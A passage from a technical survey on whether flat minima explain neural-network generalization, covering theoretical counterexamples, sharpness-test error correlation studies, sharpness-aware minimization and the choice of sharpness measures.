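The paper states this result for all the flattest networks, which is too broad. It argues that Gaussian inputs rule out memorizing networks like those Wen and colleagues built. But d Gaussian inputs in d dimensions are linearly independent, so even without a bias, a unit can be active on one training example and off on the rest. A network made of such units reaches the smallest trace of any network that fits the data, and its outputs on new inputs can be far from the true labels. The paper's formula for the trace does not account for such networks because it assumes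 each unit is about as active on the training examples as on new ones. Wen and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring more than d log d examples. With n = d, flatness does not guarantee evenly spread weights, so they must be assumed separately.

### Perfectly flat minima in convex problems

These failures do not depend on the complicated loss surfaces of neural networks. *Flat Minima and Generalization* constructs an example with a smooth convex loss and a ρ-flat minimum, where the training loss is exactly zero everywhere within distance ρ of the minimum.

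Each example z is a string of 2ⁿ random bits, and the loss is

½ max(√(Σ zᵢwᵢ² + u²) − ρ, 0)²,

where u is one additional weight. With n examples, a given bit is 0 in all of them with probability 2⁻ⁿ. There are 2ⁿ bits, so with a probability of about 63% at least one bit is 0 throughout the training set. Setting its weight to 1 and all the others to 0 gives a training loss of zero, and moving the weights by up to ρ leaves it at zero. But the bit is 1 in half of all new examples, so the expected test loss is ¼(1 − ρ)², or 0.2 for ρ = 0.1, however large n is. In the same problem, the point u = ρ with all other weights at zero is a sharp minimum with zero test loss. So is the origin, which is perfectly flat as well.

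The paper also shows that gradient descent on the worst loss within a ball of radius r, the method that SAM approximates, can end up at the bad kind of minimum. Copying the construction into T perpendicular groups of weights makes each of T steps move a distance of about η(r − ρ) in a bad direction. The steps add up to a distance of about η(r − ρ)√T, so the test loss is of order η²(r − ρ)²T. If r exceeds ρ by about 1/√T, the test loss can be of constant order even though the method converges to a flat minimum. Ordinary gradient descent has a test loss of order 1/n on such problems.

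This is a worst case, in which the number of weights is exponential in the number of examples (about a billion for n = 30) and the loss corresponds to no particular regression or classification task. It still rules out any general theorem that derives a low test loss from flatness and convexity alone.

### Logistic loss and flat networks that fit any labels

Cross-entropy, unlike squared loss, loses its curvature as predictions become confident. Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, return to one-input networks, now with labels of 1 and −1 and the logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−yf(x))). This is cross-entropy for two classes. If q is the probability that the network gives to the correct label, the Hessian is

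H = average of q(1 − q)∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ − average of yᵢ(1 − q)∇²f(xᵢ).

In the first term, the gradients are multiplied by q(1 − q), a factor that is absent with squared loss. This factor is ¼ when the output is 0 and about 10⁻¹³ when the output is 30. A network with large outputs can therefore have large gradients, and be a very wiggly function, even though its loss has little curvature.

Qiao and Wang use this to fit any labels. Their construction takes n equally spaced inputs in [−1, 1] and an output size γ.

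1. Choose the function that equals γ at every example labelled 1, equals −γ at every example labelled −1, and is straight in between. A small shift keeps the kinks off the training inputs, so that the Hessian exists.
2. Build it with one hidden unit per example. The slope changes by at most about 2nγ at each kink, so the incoming and outgoing weights can both be of order √(nγ).
3. Each derivative of f with respect to a weight is then also of order √(nγ). There are about 3n weights, so ‖∇f‖² is of order n²γ.
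4. Every training example has the correct sign with output γ, so q(1 − q) and 1 − q are both below e^(−γ). The largest eigenvalue of ∇²f is at most 2.

Adding up the two parts of the Hessian gives

λ_max of order (n²γ + 1)e^(−γ).

As γ grows, the exponential factor shrinks faster than the polynomial factor grows, so λ_max approaches zero. The training loss also approaches zero. For n = 100 and γ = 30, the formula gives 300,000 × 9.4 × 10⁻¹⁴, or about 3 × 10⁻⁸. Gradient descent could settle at a point this flat with any reasonable step size.

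Flatness therefore cannot guarantee generalization under logistic loss, even for a network with one input. The result makes precise what Neyshabur and colleagues had observed in experiments. Rescaling the two layers against each other could not produce this result, because rescaling can flatten a minimum only to a limited extent.

How much this raises the test error depends on the label noise. The sign of the constructed function at a new input is the label of the nearest training example. If 10% of labels are flipped at random, the network is wrong whenever exactly one of the stored label and the new label is flipped, which happens 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time. The best possible classifier is wrong 10% of the time. For a noise rate p, the excess error is p(1 − 2p), which never exceeds 12.5 percentage points. The logistic loss has no such limit, because it grows in proportion to γ. With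 γ = 30, its average over new labels at the training inputs is about 0.18 × 30 = 5.4, compared with 0.33 for the best predictor.

With one-dimensional inputs and noise-free labels, the flat memorizing network would classify well once the examples were dense enough. It fails in zero-one error only when labels are noisy, but its logistic loss can be arbitrarily large.

### Flatness where predictions are uncertain

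The positive half of Qiao and Wang's paper starts from the examples on which the network is not confident. Choose a threshold γ and let n_γ be the number of training examples with |f(xᵢ)| ≤ γ. On each of these, q(1 − q) is at least

Γ(γ) = e^(−γ)/(1 + e^(−γ))²,

which is 0.15 for γ = 1.5. Dropping all the other examples from the first part of the Hessian leaves the squared-loss argument with an additional factor of Γ(γ). The second part is at most 2x_max times the training loss L, where x_max ≥ 1 bounds the size of the inputs, because 1 − q is never larger than −ln q. The result is

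1 + 2∫|f″(x)|h(x)dx ≤ (n / (n_γ Γ(γ))) × (λ_max + 2x_max L).

The weight h serves the same purpose as g but counts only the uncertain examples, so it is zero outside their range. Inside that range, a flat network must be fairly smooth. This limit on roughness weakens exponentially as γ grows, and it has to weaken because some flat networks memorize their training data.

The inequality gives a minimum value for λ_max in the earlier example of 100 alternating labels, where straight lines now join the outputs γ and −γ. The last column shows the order of magnitude from the construction, without its constant factor.

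| Output size γ | λ_max must be at least about | Order of λ_max in the construction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 280 | 3,700 |
| 5 | 47 | 340 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 30 | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |

The table suggests why training does not usually reach these networks. A network normally starts with small outputs. To memorize alternating labels with outputs of 30, it would first have to pass through outputs of 1 to 5, where the curvature is far above 2/η for ordinary step sizes.

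Qiao and Wang's experiments fit this explanation. They trained networks with 400 hidden units on 80, 160 and 400 examples, where the true probability of label 1 was 73% in the middle of the range and 27% at the ends. With step sizes of 0.8 or 1, gradient descent found simple functions close to the truth. Smaller steps gave lower training loss and more complex functions. Excess logistic loss and excess zero-one error were both lowest at an intermediate step size. Even at a step size of 0.01, λ_max rose to about 2/η and the outputs stayed finite.

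The barrier grows as n², so it is lower with few examples. With ten examples, coin-flip labels and a step size of 1, gradient descent got past it. After 100,000 steps the training loss was close to zero, λ_max was approaching 0 instead of hovering around 2, and the network had badly overfitted. Gradient descent can also end up past the barrier by starting there. Qiao and Wang initialized a network to fit 80 examples with outputs of about 10, and training with a step size of 0.5 slowly made its predictions more confident over a million steps.

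The smoothness limit does not by itself bound test loss, because the set of uncertain examples depends on the network and could be empty. Qiao and Wang therefore assume that the excess logistic loss, the test loss minus the loss of the true probabilities, goes to zero at any rate as n grows. Under this assumption, the network's uncertain region nearly matches the true one, where the probability of label 1 is well away from 0 and 1. A threshold of 1.5 corresponds to probabilities between 18% and 82%.

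On the interval spanned by this region, slightly shortened at both ends, flatness improves the slow rate to a fast one, with excess logistic loss at most of order n^(−2/5), up to logarithms. This is the best possible rate for functions whose total change in slope is limited. The theorem holds for networks of any width with λ_max ≤ 2/η. It also requires bounded outputs, a true function that is not too wiggly for the step size, and a training loss on the interval no higher than that of the true function.

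The bound on excess logistic loss also implies a bound on excess zero-one error. If the true probability is p and the network's probability q is on the wrong side of ½, the excess error is |2p − 1|, which is at most 2|p − q|. The excess logistic loss is the KL divergence between the two probabilities, which is at least 2(p − q)², so the excess error is at most √(2 × excess logistic loss). This bound shrinks as n^(−1/5), so halving it takes 32 times as much data.

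### Extra conditions that restore a guarantee

A limit on the size of the weights is the most direct repair. For networks with outputs of at most B, Qiao and Wang bound the gap between training and test logistic loss by roughly

(B⁴‖w‖²/n²)^(1/5),

leaving out logarithms and the range of the inputs. The gap vanishes whenever the weight norm grows more slowly than n. The proof does not use flatness. Half the squared norm limits the total slope change, and a short list of functions is enough to approximate every function with a given total. For the flat memorizing network, ‖w‖² is of order n²γ and B is γ, so the bound is of order γ however many examples there are. In the experiments above, the total slope change did not increase with n at a fixed step size, so the condition is a realistic one for these small networks.

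Flatness limits the norm indirectly. In each of the positive proofs about networks, low curvature implies that some sum of products of weights is small. This implication fails if a unit is active on very few examples, or only on examples with confident predictions. The proofs' other conditions either prevent one of these two cases or keep the noise too low to matter.

| Setting | Loss | With flatness alone | Extra condition | Guarantee with it |
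|---|---|---|---|---|
| One input | Squared | Weak control near the ends of the data | Inputs inside the range, training loss at most the noise level | Error of order n^(−4/5) |
| d inputs, uniform in a ball | Squared | Rate no better than n^(−2/(d+1)) | Data on m-dimensional pieces | Gap of order n^(−1/(2m+4)) |
| d inputs, uniform in a ball | Squared | Rate no better than n^(−2/(d+1)) | Small weight norm | Gap of order n^(−1/4) |
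| Inputs on a sphere | Squared | Any labels fit | No hidden biases, inputs spread uniformly | Gap of order n^(−1/4) |
| Product of two signs, smallest trace | Squared and zero-one | Wrong on all unseen inputs | No hidden biases, more than d log d examples | Error of order d/n |
| Multi-index labels, smallest trace | Squared | Memorizing networks exist when n = d | Evenly spread weights, almost no noise | Excess loss falls as a power of n |
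| One input | Logistic | Any labels fit | Weight norm grows more slowly than n | Gap goes to zero |
| One input | Logistic | Any labels fit | Excess loss already going to zero, inputs in the uncertain range | Excess loss of order n^(−2/5) |

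## Whether measured sharpness predicts test error in practice

In theory, a flat network can either generalize or memorize, so only measurement can show which kind ordinary training produces. Researchers train many networks, measure the sharpness and test error of each, and check whether the two rankings agree. The results range from strong agreement to a clear reversal, in which flatter networks have higher test error. Much of the conflict comes from which networks a study compares and which version of sharpness it uses. Results also depend on whether the study normalizes the networks' scores and whether it predicts test error, test loss or the generalization gap.

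Most studies report Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of networks that sharpness ranks correctly by test error minus the share it ranks incorrectly. A τ of 0.6 means that 80% of pairs are ranked correctly, 0 is no better than chance, and −1 means that every pair is ranked incorrectly.

### Batch size and the first correlations

The modern debate began with Keskar and colleagues in 2016. They trained six networks on images and speech with the Adam optimizer, using batches of either 256 examples or a tenth of the training set. They trained each network from five random initializations until the loss stopped improving. They measured sharpness as the largest rise in loss within their box at ε = 0.001.

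| Network | Test accuracy, small batches | Test accuracy, large batches | Sharpness, small batches | Sharpness, large batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, speech (TIMIT) | 64.0% | 59.5% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.0% | 77.3% | 28.6 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 87.3% | 8.7 | 925 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.6% | 46.5% | 29.9 | 259 |
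| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.1% | 57.8% | 12.8 | 422 |

Large batches gave sharper minima and lower accuracy than small batches in all six comparisons. But the size of the increase in sharpness was a poor guide to the size of the drop in accuracy. Sharpness rose 167-fold on MNIST, where accuracy fell by 0.2 points, and 33-fold for the deep CIFAR-100 network, where accuracy fell by 5.3 points.

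Within each row only the batch size changed, so batch size could have caused both differences even if sharpness had no effect. Keskar and colleagues also tried to improve large-batch training with methods such as data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) and adversarial training. These methods recovered some of the lost accuracy, but the minima stayed relatively sharp. At least part of the accuracy loss therefore did not depend on sharpness.

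### Ten thousand networks

A correlation over two batch sizes is weak evidence, and later work varied many settings at once. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a dataset of street-view house numbers. They varied batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and optimizer, and stopped each run when the cross-entropy reached a fixed threshold. They then compared 40 measures with the gap between test and training error.

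Sharpness measures, both Keskar's and those from PAC-Bayes bounds, predicted the generalization gap best overall. Many norm measures did badly, and some ranked the networks backwards, especially when training involved more randomness. The bound based on the product of spectral norms, which resembles the 2017 margin bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, had a very strong negative correlation with the gap.

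Jiang and colleagues recognized that τ can overstate how well a measure predicts the generalization gap. They considered a hypothetical measure that captures only a network's depth and guesses at random between networks of equal depth. On their networks it would reach a τ of 0.36, because depth affects the gap. So they also computed a second coefficient, Ψ, by calculating τ within small groups of networks that differ in a single setting, averaging over the groups for that setting, and then averaging over the seven settings. The depth measure's Ψ is only 0.11.

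Averaging can still hide failures. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues made this objection in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020), as Andriushchenko and colleagues report, and proposed judging measures by distributional robustness instead, which means that a good measure should work in every setting. Suppose a measure has a correlation of 0.8 for six of the seven settings and −0.8 for width. Ψ is then (6 × 0.8 − 0.8)/7 = 0.57, which looks respectable, although the measure gets 90% of the comparisons between widths wrong.

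Grids like this one can also measure the same effect several times. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that learning rate, batch size, momentum and, in normalized networks, weight decay all change the amount of noise in training. If more noise leads to both flatter minima and lower test error, sharpness will seem to predict test error whichever of these settings is varied, for the same reason each time.

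### Which networks a study compares

In 2023 Andriushchenko and colleagues tested whether sharpness predicts test error in larger and newer networks. They compared only networks with the same architecture and measured sharpness on the same training examples. Their main measure was worst-case adaptive sharpness, which lets each weight move in proportion to its size, computed on groups of 256 examples. They looked for either a high correlation between sharpness and test error or a weaker pattern, in which the flattest networks do well even if some sharp ones do too.

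Neither pattern appeared in any of their settings:

- **Image classifiers trained on ImageNet.** The 56 vision transformers had test errors between 21.8% and 37.2%. The correlation with sharpness was near zero or negative, depending on how the study treated the scores.
- **Classifiers fine-tuned from CLIP,** a model pretrained on images with captions. Sharpness did not identify which of the 72 networks had the lowest ImageNet error. On sketches, artistic renditions and unusually hard photographs, the flatter networks did consistently worse.
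- **Classifiers fine-tuned from BERT,** a language model. These 50 networks differed only in their random seed. On a test set designed to expose shortcuts in language understanding, their errors ran from 45% to 95%, yet the correlation with sharpness never exceeded 0.04.

Newer architectures, larger datasets or incomplete training could each have explained the failure, so Andriushchenko and colleagues went back to CIFAR-10. They trained 200 ResNet-18 networks and 200 vision transformers, and kept only those with at most 1% training error. For the ResNets, sharpness and test error were strongly correlated among networks trained with the same data augmentation and the same use of mixup, which blends pairs of training images. Across all the ResNets, the correlation was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on the version of the sharpness measure.

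Such a reversal can arise simply from pooling networks trained with and without augmentation. Suppose three networks trained without augmentation have sharpness 1, 2 and 3 and test errors of 10%, 11% and 12%. Three others, trained with augmentation, have sharpness 4, 5 and 6 and test errors of 5%, 6% and 7%. Sharpness correctly orders the test errors of all six pairs within the groups but reverses the order for all nine pairs across them, so Kendall's τ is (6 − 9)/15 = −0.2.

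*An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* describes 20 runs of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for each of four ways of augmenting the data. Within each group, higher sharpness went with a larger generalization gap (Spearman's rank correlation was between 0.58 and 0.73). The paper presents the results as support for flatness, but across the groups the order was mostly reversed. Networks trained without augmentation had the lowest average sharpness, 2.5, and the lowest test accuracy, 73.5%. With basic cropping and flipping, sharpness rose to 4.3 and accuracy to 82.1%.

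The amount of training data has a similar effect, which Fan and colleagues measured using the volume of the region around the trained weights where the loss stays below 0.1. They choose 500 random directions, scaled to the size of the weights, and record how far the weights can move along each one before the loss exceeds 0.1. The volume is proportional to the average of rⁿ, where r is the distance and n is the number of weights. With a million weights, a distance that is 1% longer contributes about e^9950 times as much to the average, so the longest distance determines the estimate. The absolute volumes are therefore unreliable, but the differences between networks were usually much larger than the error.

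On MNIST, a network trained on 60 examples reached 67.5% test accuracy, and one trained on all 60,000 reached 97.7%. When both were measured on those 60 examples, the more accurate network had the smaller low-loss region around its minimum. The region also shrinks with more training data when each network is measured on its own training set. The longest distance within the region falls roughly as a power of the number of examples, with an exponent of −0.18 for this network, so a thousand times more data cuts it to about 28% of its original length.

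Wrong labels also shrink the region. When Fan and colleagues added mislabelled images to 6,000 MNIST or 5,000 CIFAR-10 examples, even about 3% of extra bad data led to noticeably smaller volumes on the original examples and worse generalization. A sharper minimum of the same loss can therefore mean either that the network has learned more about the task or that it has memorized errors. When the training set stayed fixed and only the batch size changed, larger volumes went with higher test accuracy, as Keskar and colleagues had found.

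### Which measure it uses

Different measures of sharpness can rank predictors differently, even in a model simple enough to solve by hand. Andriushchenko and colleagues studied a linear predictor trained with squared loss, where each coefficient is a product of two weights, βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ. With suitably scaled perturbations, average-case sharpness is proportional to the sum of |βᵢ| and worst-case sharpness to the largest |βᵢ|. A predictor with coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0) is therefore flatter on average than one with (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4), because its sum is 1 rather than 1.6, but sharper in the worst case, because its largest coefficient is 1 rather than 0.4.

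The better measure, average-case or worst-case sharpness, depends on the data. A small sum of coefficient magnitudes suggests low test error if most of the true coefficients are zero, and a small maximum does if they are all of similar size. Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 such models on a task where 90% of the coefficients were zero. Average-case adaptive sharpness had a correlation of about 0.8 with test loss, while worst-case adaptive sharpness could even be negatively correlated with it. Nobody knows which case a photograph dataset resembles, or whether this distinction is the one that matters there.

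Results on grokking (delayed generalization) conflict more strongly. Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, trained a two-layer transformer on modular arithmetic for a million steps. They tracked the relative flatness of the last layer, a measure on which lower values mean a flatter minimum. It stayed high while the network memorized and fell steeply as validation accuracy began to rise. Another candidate signal, the clustering of same-class examples in the last hidden layer, appeared earlier, during memorization.

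Fan and colleagues also used modular arithmetic, with a one-hidden-layer network, and found the reverse. Between 500 and 5,000 epochs, training loss hardly changed and test accuracy rose greatly, while the volume of the low-loss region shrank steadily. By their measure, the network moved from a flat minimum to a sharp one. Both findings can be right, because relative flatness covers only the last layer and the volume covers every weight. The architectures also differ. Still, the two experiments show that any claim that a network "became flatter" must name the measure.

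A measure can also correlate well with the gap on one architecture and poorly on another. The convolutional measure in *An accurate flatness measure* adapts relative flatness to networks that average their features over the image before the last layer. For each example, it sums p(1 − p) times the squared length of the class's weights over all classes, where p is the predicted probability of the class, and multiplies the sum by the squared length of the averaged features. Over 84 versions of a pretrained ResNet-18, its Spearman correlation with the gap was 0.76. The correlation was 0.44 for DenseNet-121 and 0.12 for VGG-16, although the paper describes the pattern as consistent.

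The formula also omits the cross terms between classes that relative flatness includes. As with the proxy that Opazo criticized, its value therefore changes when the weights of every class shift by the same amount, even though the predictions stay the same. Ordinary training would rarely produce a large shift like this, but smaller shifts could add noise to the ranking.

#### Sharpness along a path

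The strongest recent correlation with test error comes from directional sharpness, which Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026) describe in *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*. They take five or ten SAM steps from the trained weights, each on a fresh batch of 8 or 16 examples. At each step they compute the length of the gradient, with every entry scaled by the size of its weight, multiply it by the radius ρ, square the result and divide by the loss on the batch. Directional sharpness is the standard deviation of the logarithm of this ratio over the steps, so it is low when the ratio stays steady.

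One study compared directional sharpness with older measures on 1,152 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using four architectures and four optimizers, all stopped at a cross-entropy of 0.01. Directional sharpness had a Kendall's τ of about 0.70 with the gap between training and test loss, so it ordered about 85% of pairs of networks correctly. Worst-case adaptive sharpness reached 0.58, or 79% of pairs, and two versions of a faster one-step estimate reached 0.26 and 0.43. Directional sharpness took 0.2 seconds to compute, compared with 0.9 seconds for accuracy on the test set and 210 seconds for worst-case sharpness.

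Two of the four optimizers in the grid were SAM and its adaptive variant, and the measure is itself a short run of SAM, so some of its success may come from separating SAM-trained networks from the others. Tan and colleagues prove, under assumptions about smoothness and gradient noise, that if SAM's loss stays bounded near a minimum, then the expected squared sharpness along its path stays bounded too, but this result does not show that sharpness predicts test error.

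Directional sharpness is meant to help an outsider certify a network without seeing its training data. Tan and colleagues therefore tested it on pairs of networks, one sound and one faulty, that looked equally accurate. In one pair, the faulty network had trained on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the labels wrong. Its directional sharpness was 5.6 times that of the sound network, while ordinary adaptive sharpness was almost the same for both. Directional sharpness detected the bad labels, but it would have been misleading as a predictor of test error, because the two networks had the same accuracy on the standard test set. In another pair, the accuracies were 88% and 75% on the full test set but equal on a hand-picked set of 100 images. Both measures ranked that pair correctly. Each comparison rests on a single pair of networks.

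### Whether it normalizes the scores

Adaptive sharpness removes the effect of rescaling one layer relative to another, but a more confident network still looks flatter. Logit normalization deals with this by dividing each example's scores by their standard deviation across the classes before computing the loss.

Among the 56 vision transformers of Andriushchenko and colleagues, the flattest networks tended to have the highest test error when sharpness was measured without normalization. With normalization, the networks split into two clusters according to whether training had randomly switched off units or layers, and the clusters did not match the test errors. For the CIFAR-10 vision transformers, the correlation between sharpness and test error was −0.68 without normalization. Normalization can remove a misleading trend, but in these experiments it did not make sharpness a useful predictor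 of test error.

Confidence probably also explains part of the most striking result in favour of sharp minima. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 ten times under each of six recipes, using the same ten initializations and data orders for every recipe. They measured relative flatness and the Fisher–Rao norm, which grows with how quickly the loss changes as all the weights are scaled up together. Lower values of both measures mean flatter minima. The training accuracies in the table are the test accuracy plus the reported gap.

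| Training recipe | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100% | 72.0% | 0.03 | 35 |
| Weight decay | 100% | 72.1% | 0.07 | 60 |
| SAM | 100% | 79.4% | 0.11 | 75 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 100% | 80.2% | 0.13 | 89 |
| Augmentation | 99.0% | 88.6% | 3.9 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 97.7% | 90.8% | 5.6 | 4,971 |

Each row of the table has higher accuracy than the row above it and a sharper minimum on both measures. The flat-minima hypothesis predicts the opposite ranking by sharpness.

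However, the largest jump comes where training accuracy drops below 100%. A network that still makes training mistakes has a higher loss and less extreme predictions, and hence more curvature. The plain network was also badly overconfident, with an average confidence on test images that differed from its accuracy by 18.6 percentage points, against 1.4 points for the best recipe. Neither measure in the table normalizes the scores, so it is unclear how much of the trend would remain after normalization.

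In a smaller experiment, Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams trained a small network to separate two rings of points, moving the inner ring progressively closer to the outer one. Every network fitted the training data and made no test errors, so the objection that the sharper networks fit worse doesn't apply. Sharpness still rose as the gap narrowed, because the boundary had less room. When they randomized labels instead, sharpness rose much further and test accuracy fell. High sharpness in this experiment can come from a hard but learnable task as well as from memorization, which matches what Fan and colleagues found when they added good and bad data.

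### Whether it predicts error, loss or the gap

Jiang and colleagues predicted the gap between training and test zero-one error, Andriushchenko and colleagues mainly predicted the test error itself, and Tan and colleagues predicted the gap between training and test cross-entropy. The first two measures rank networks identically if every network fits all its training examples, but otherwise their rankings can differ.

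In TinyImageNet runs by Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, augmentation cut the gap between training and test accuracy from 49.6 to 20.0 percentage points, mostly by lowering training accuracy from about 100% to 71%. Test accuracy hardly moved, from 50.3% to 50.8%. Meanwhile the Fisher–Rao norm, a measure of sharpness, rose from 0.5 to 26. Judged by the gap, these runs would clearly count against the flat-minima hypothesis, but there is almost no difference in test error to explain.

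Cross-entropy also depends on how confident a network is in its mistakes. Suppose two networks each mislabel 5% of new examples and are nearly certain and correct on the rest. If the first gives the right class a probability of 1% when it is wrong, its test loss is about 0.23. If the second gives it 0.01%, its loss is about 0.46. A measure that responds to confidence could predict this difference in loss well but be useless for predicting the error rate, which is the same for both networks.

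Papers do not always distinguish a gap in loss from a gap in error. *An accurate flatness measure* defines its gap as validation loss minus training loss, but each gap in its augmentation table equals 100% minus the test accuracy (for example, a gap of 26.5% for an accuracy of 73.5%). For networks that fit their training data, this is a gap in error.

### What SAM's gains show

Testing whether lowering sharpness lowers test error requires an intervention, because correlations cannot show it. The best-known attempt is sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). In 2020, Foret and colleagues reported that SAM reduced a WideResNet's test error on CIFAR-10 from 3.5% to 2.7%, or about 80 fewer mistakes on 10,000 test images.

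The matched runs by Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams confirm the gains and show that they depend on the rest of the training recipe. All three rows are for ResNet-18.

| Dataset | Plain | SAM | Augmentation | Augmentation and SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72.0% | 79.4% | 88.6% | 90.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 53.0% | 55.6% | 69.7% | 70.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 50.3% | 53.7% | 50.8% | 52.0% |

These gains do not show that low sharpness was the cause. SAM computes every training gradient at a point slightly uphill from the current weights, which changes much more than the flatness of the final minimum. It can also change which features the network learns, how confident it becomes and how closely it fits the training set. A clean test would change only sharpness, and nobody knows how to do that in a deep network.

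If SAM helped by finding flatter minima, its minima should be reliably flatter where it helps, but the results are mixed. Foret and colleagues found a much lower λ_max after SAM, and Fan and colleagues found larger low-loss regions together with higher test accuracy. But on CIFAR-10, Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams found higher accuracy at minima that were sharper by both measures in the table above. On TinyImageNet, SAM lowered the Fisher–Rao norm slightly, from 0.48 to 0.43, and also improved accuracy. Tan and colleagues trained the same VGG network with SGD and with SAM. The SAM network had the smaller gap in loss, 0.21 against 0.27, but its ordinary adaptive sharpness was slightly higher, 0.195 against 0.170.

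SAM's dependence on small batches is further evidence against the simple account that lower sharpness leads to lower test error. As Tan and colleagues note, SAM works much less well when the uphill step is computed on the whole training set, even though this comes closest to minimizing the sharpness of the training loss. The benefit probably comes from how single examples or small groups respond to the perturbation.

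One result favours an explanation based on where training ends up. Tan and colleagues cite experiments in which using SAM for only the last one to five epochs of an ordinary run gave about the same generalization as using it throughout, and the switch moved the weights to a much flatter minimum. Most of the features must already exist by then, so the late move seems to matter. But the switch changes the gradient as well as the location of the weights.

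### Training away from flat minima

Han and colleagues trained networks to be sharp by subtracting a multiple of relative flatness, a measure that is higher for sharper minima, from the training loss. With this term kept throughout training, a ResNet-10 on CIFAR-10 stayed at about 60% validation accuracy, against an optimum of about 78%. A vision transformer on a 100-class part of ImageNet reached about 38% instead of 43%. When they removed the term partway through training, relative flatness fell from about 2,210 to 1.9 on CIFAR-10, and validation accuracy recovered. They conclude that generalization requires flatness by this measure.

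The experiment shows that pushing this quantity up can do harm, but it is weaker evidence that keeping the quantity low is necessary. Han and colleagues note that the penalty and cross-entropy work against each other, because cross-entropy makes predictions more certain and the penalty acts only while they are uncertain. A network trained on both may simply learn the task less well. Han and colleagues also applied standard regularization after removing the penalty, which could account for part of the recovery.

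The claim that flatness is necessary is also hard to reconcile with the ResNet-18 results in the table of training recipes, where the most accurate networks had a relative flatness of 4,971 and the least accurate had 35. These values are not directly comparable with those of Han and colleagues, who used a closed-form upper limit instead of the full calculation, but the order within the table is the reverse of what we would expect if flatness were necessary. Han and colleagues themselves report that penalizing flatness reliably delays generalization, while encouraging it brings little improvement. They attribute this to ordinary training already leading to flat minima.

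### Whether training seeks flat minima

That explanation has partial support. Fan and colleagues compared the minimum that training found on a given dataset with other minima that also fit the data, which they obtained by training on more examples or on added wrong labels. On MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN and FashionMNIST, the minimum that training found almost always had the largest volume. On modular arithmetic and a task with two interleaved spirals, it sometimes did not once the dataset was large enough. Fan and colleagues suggest that many small minima may then have more combined volume than a few large ones. The differences in volume on these two tasks were about as large as those between random seeds, so the exceptions are not strong evidence either way.

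The optimizer and its settings matter at least as much as any general preference for flat minima. Among the 84 ResNet-18 networks in *An accurate flatness measure*, SGD with momentum reached flatter minima and smaller generalization gaps than AdamW, a variant of Adam with weight decay, at every learning rate. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that adaptive sharpness falls as the learning rate rises, especially among networks trained with the same augmentation. This fits the stability limit of 2/η on λ_max.

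A large learning rate often lowers the test error of a ResNet trained from scratch, but in fine-tuning it can destroy useful features that the network learned from a much larger dataset. The CLIP networks fine-tuned with higher learning rates ended at flatter minima but made more mistakes on sketches and renditions.
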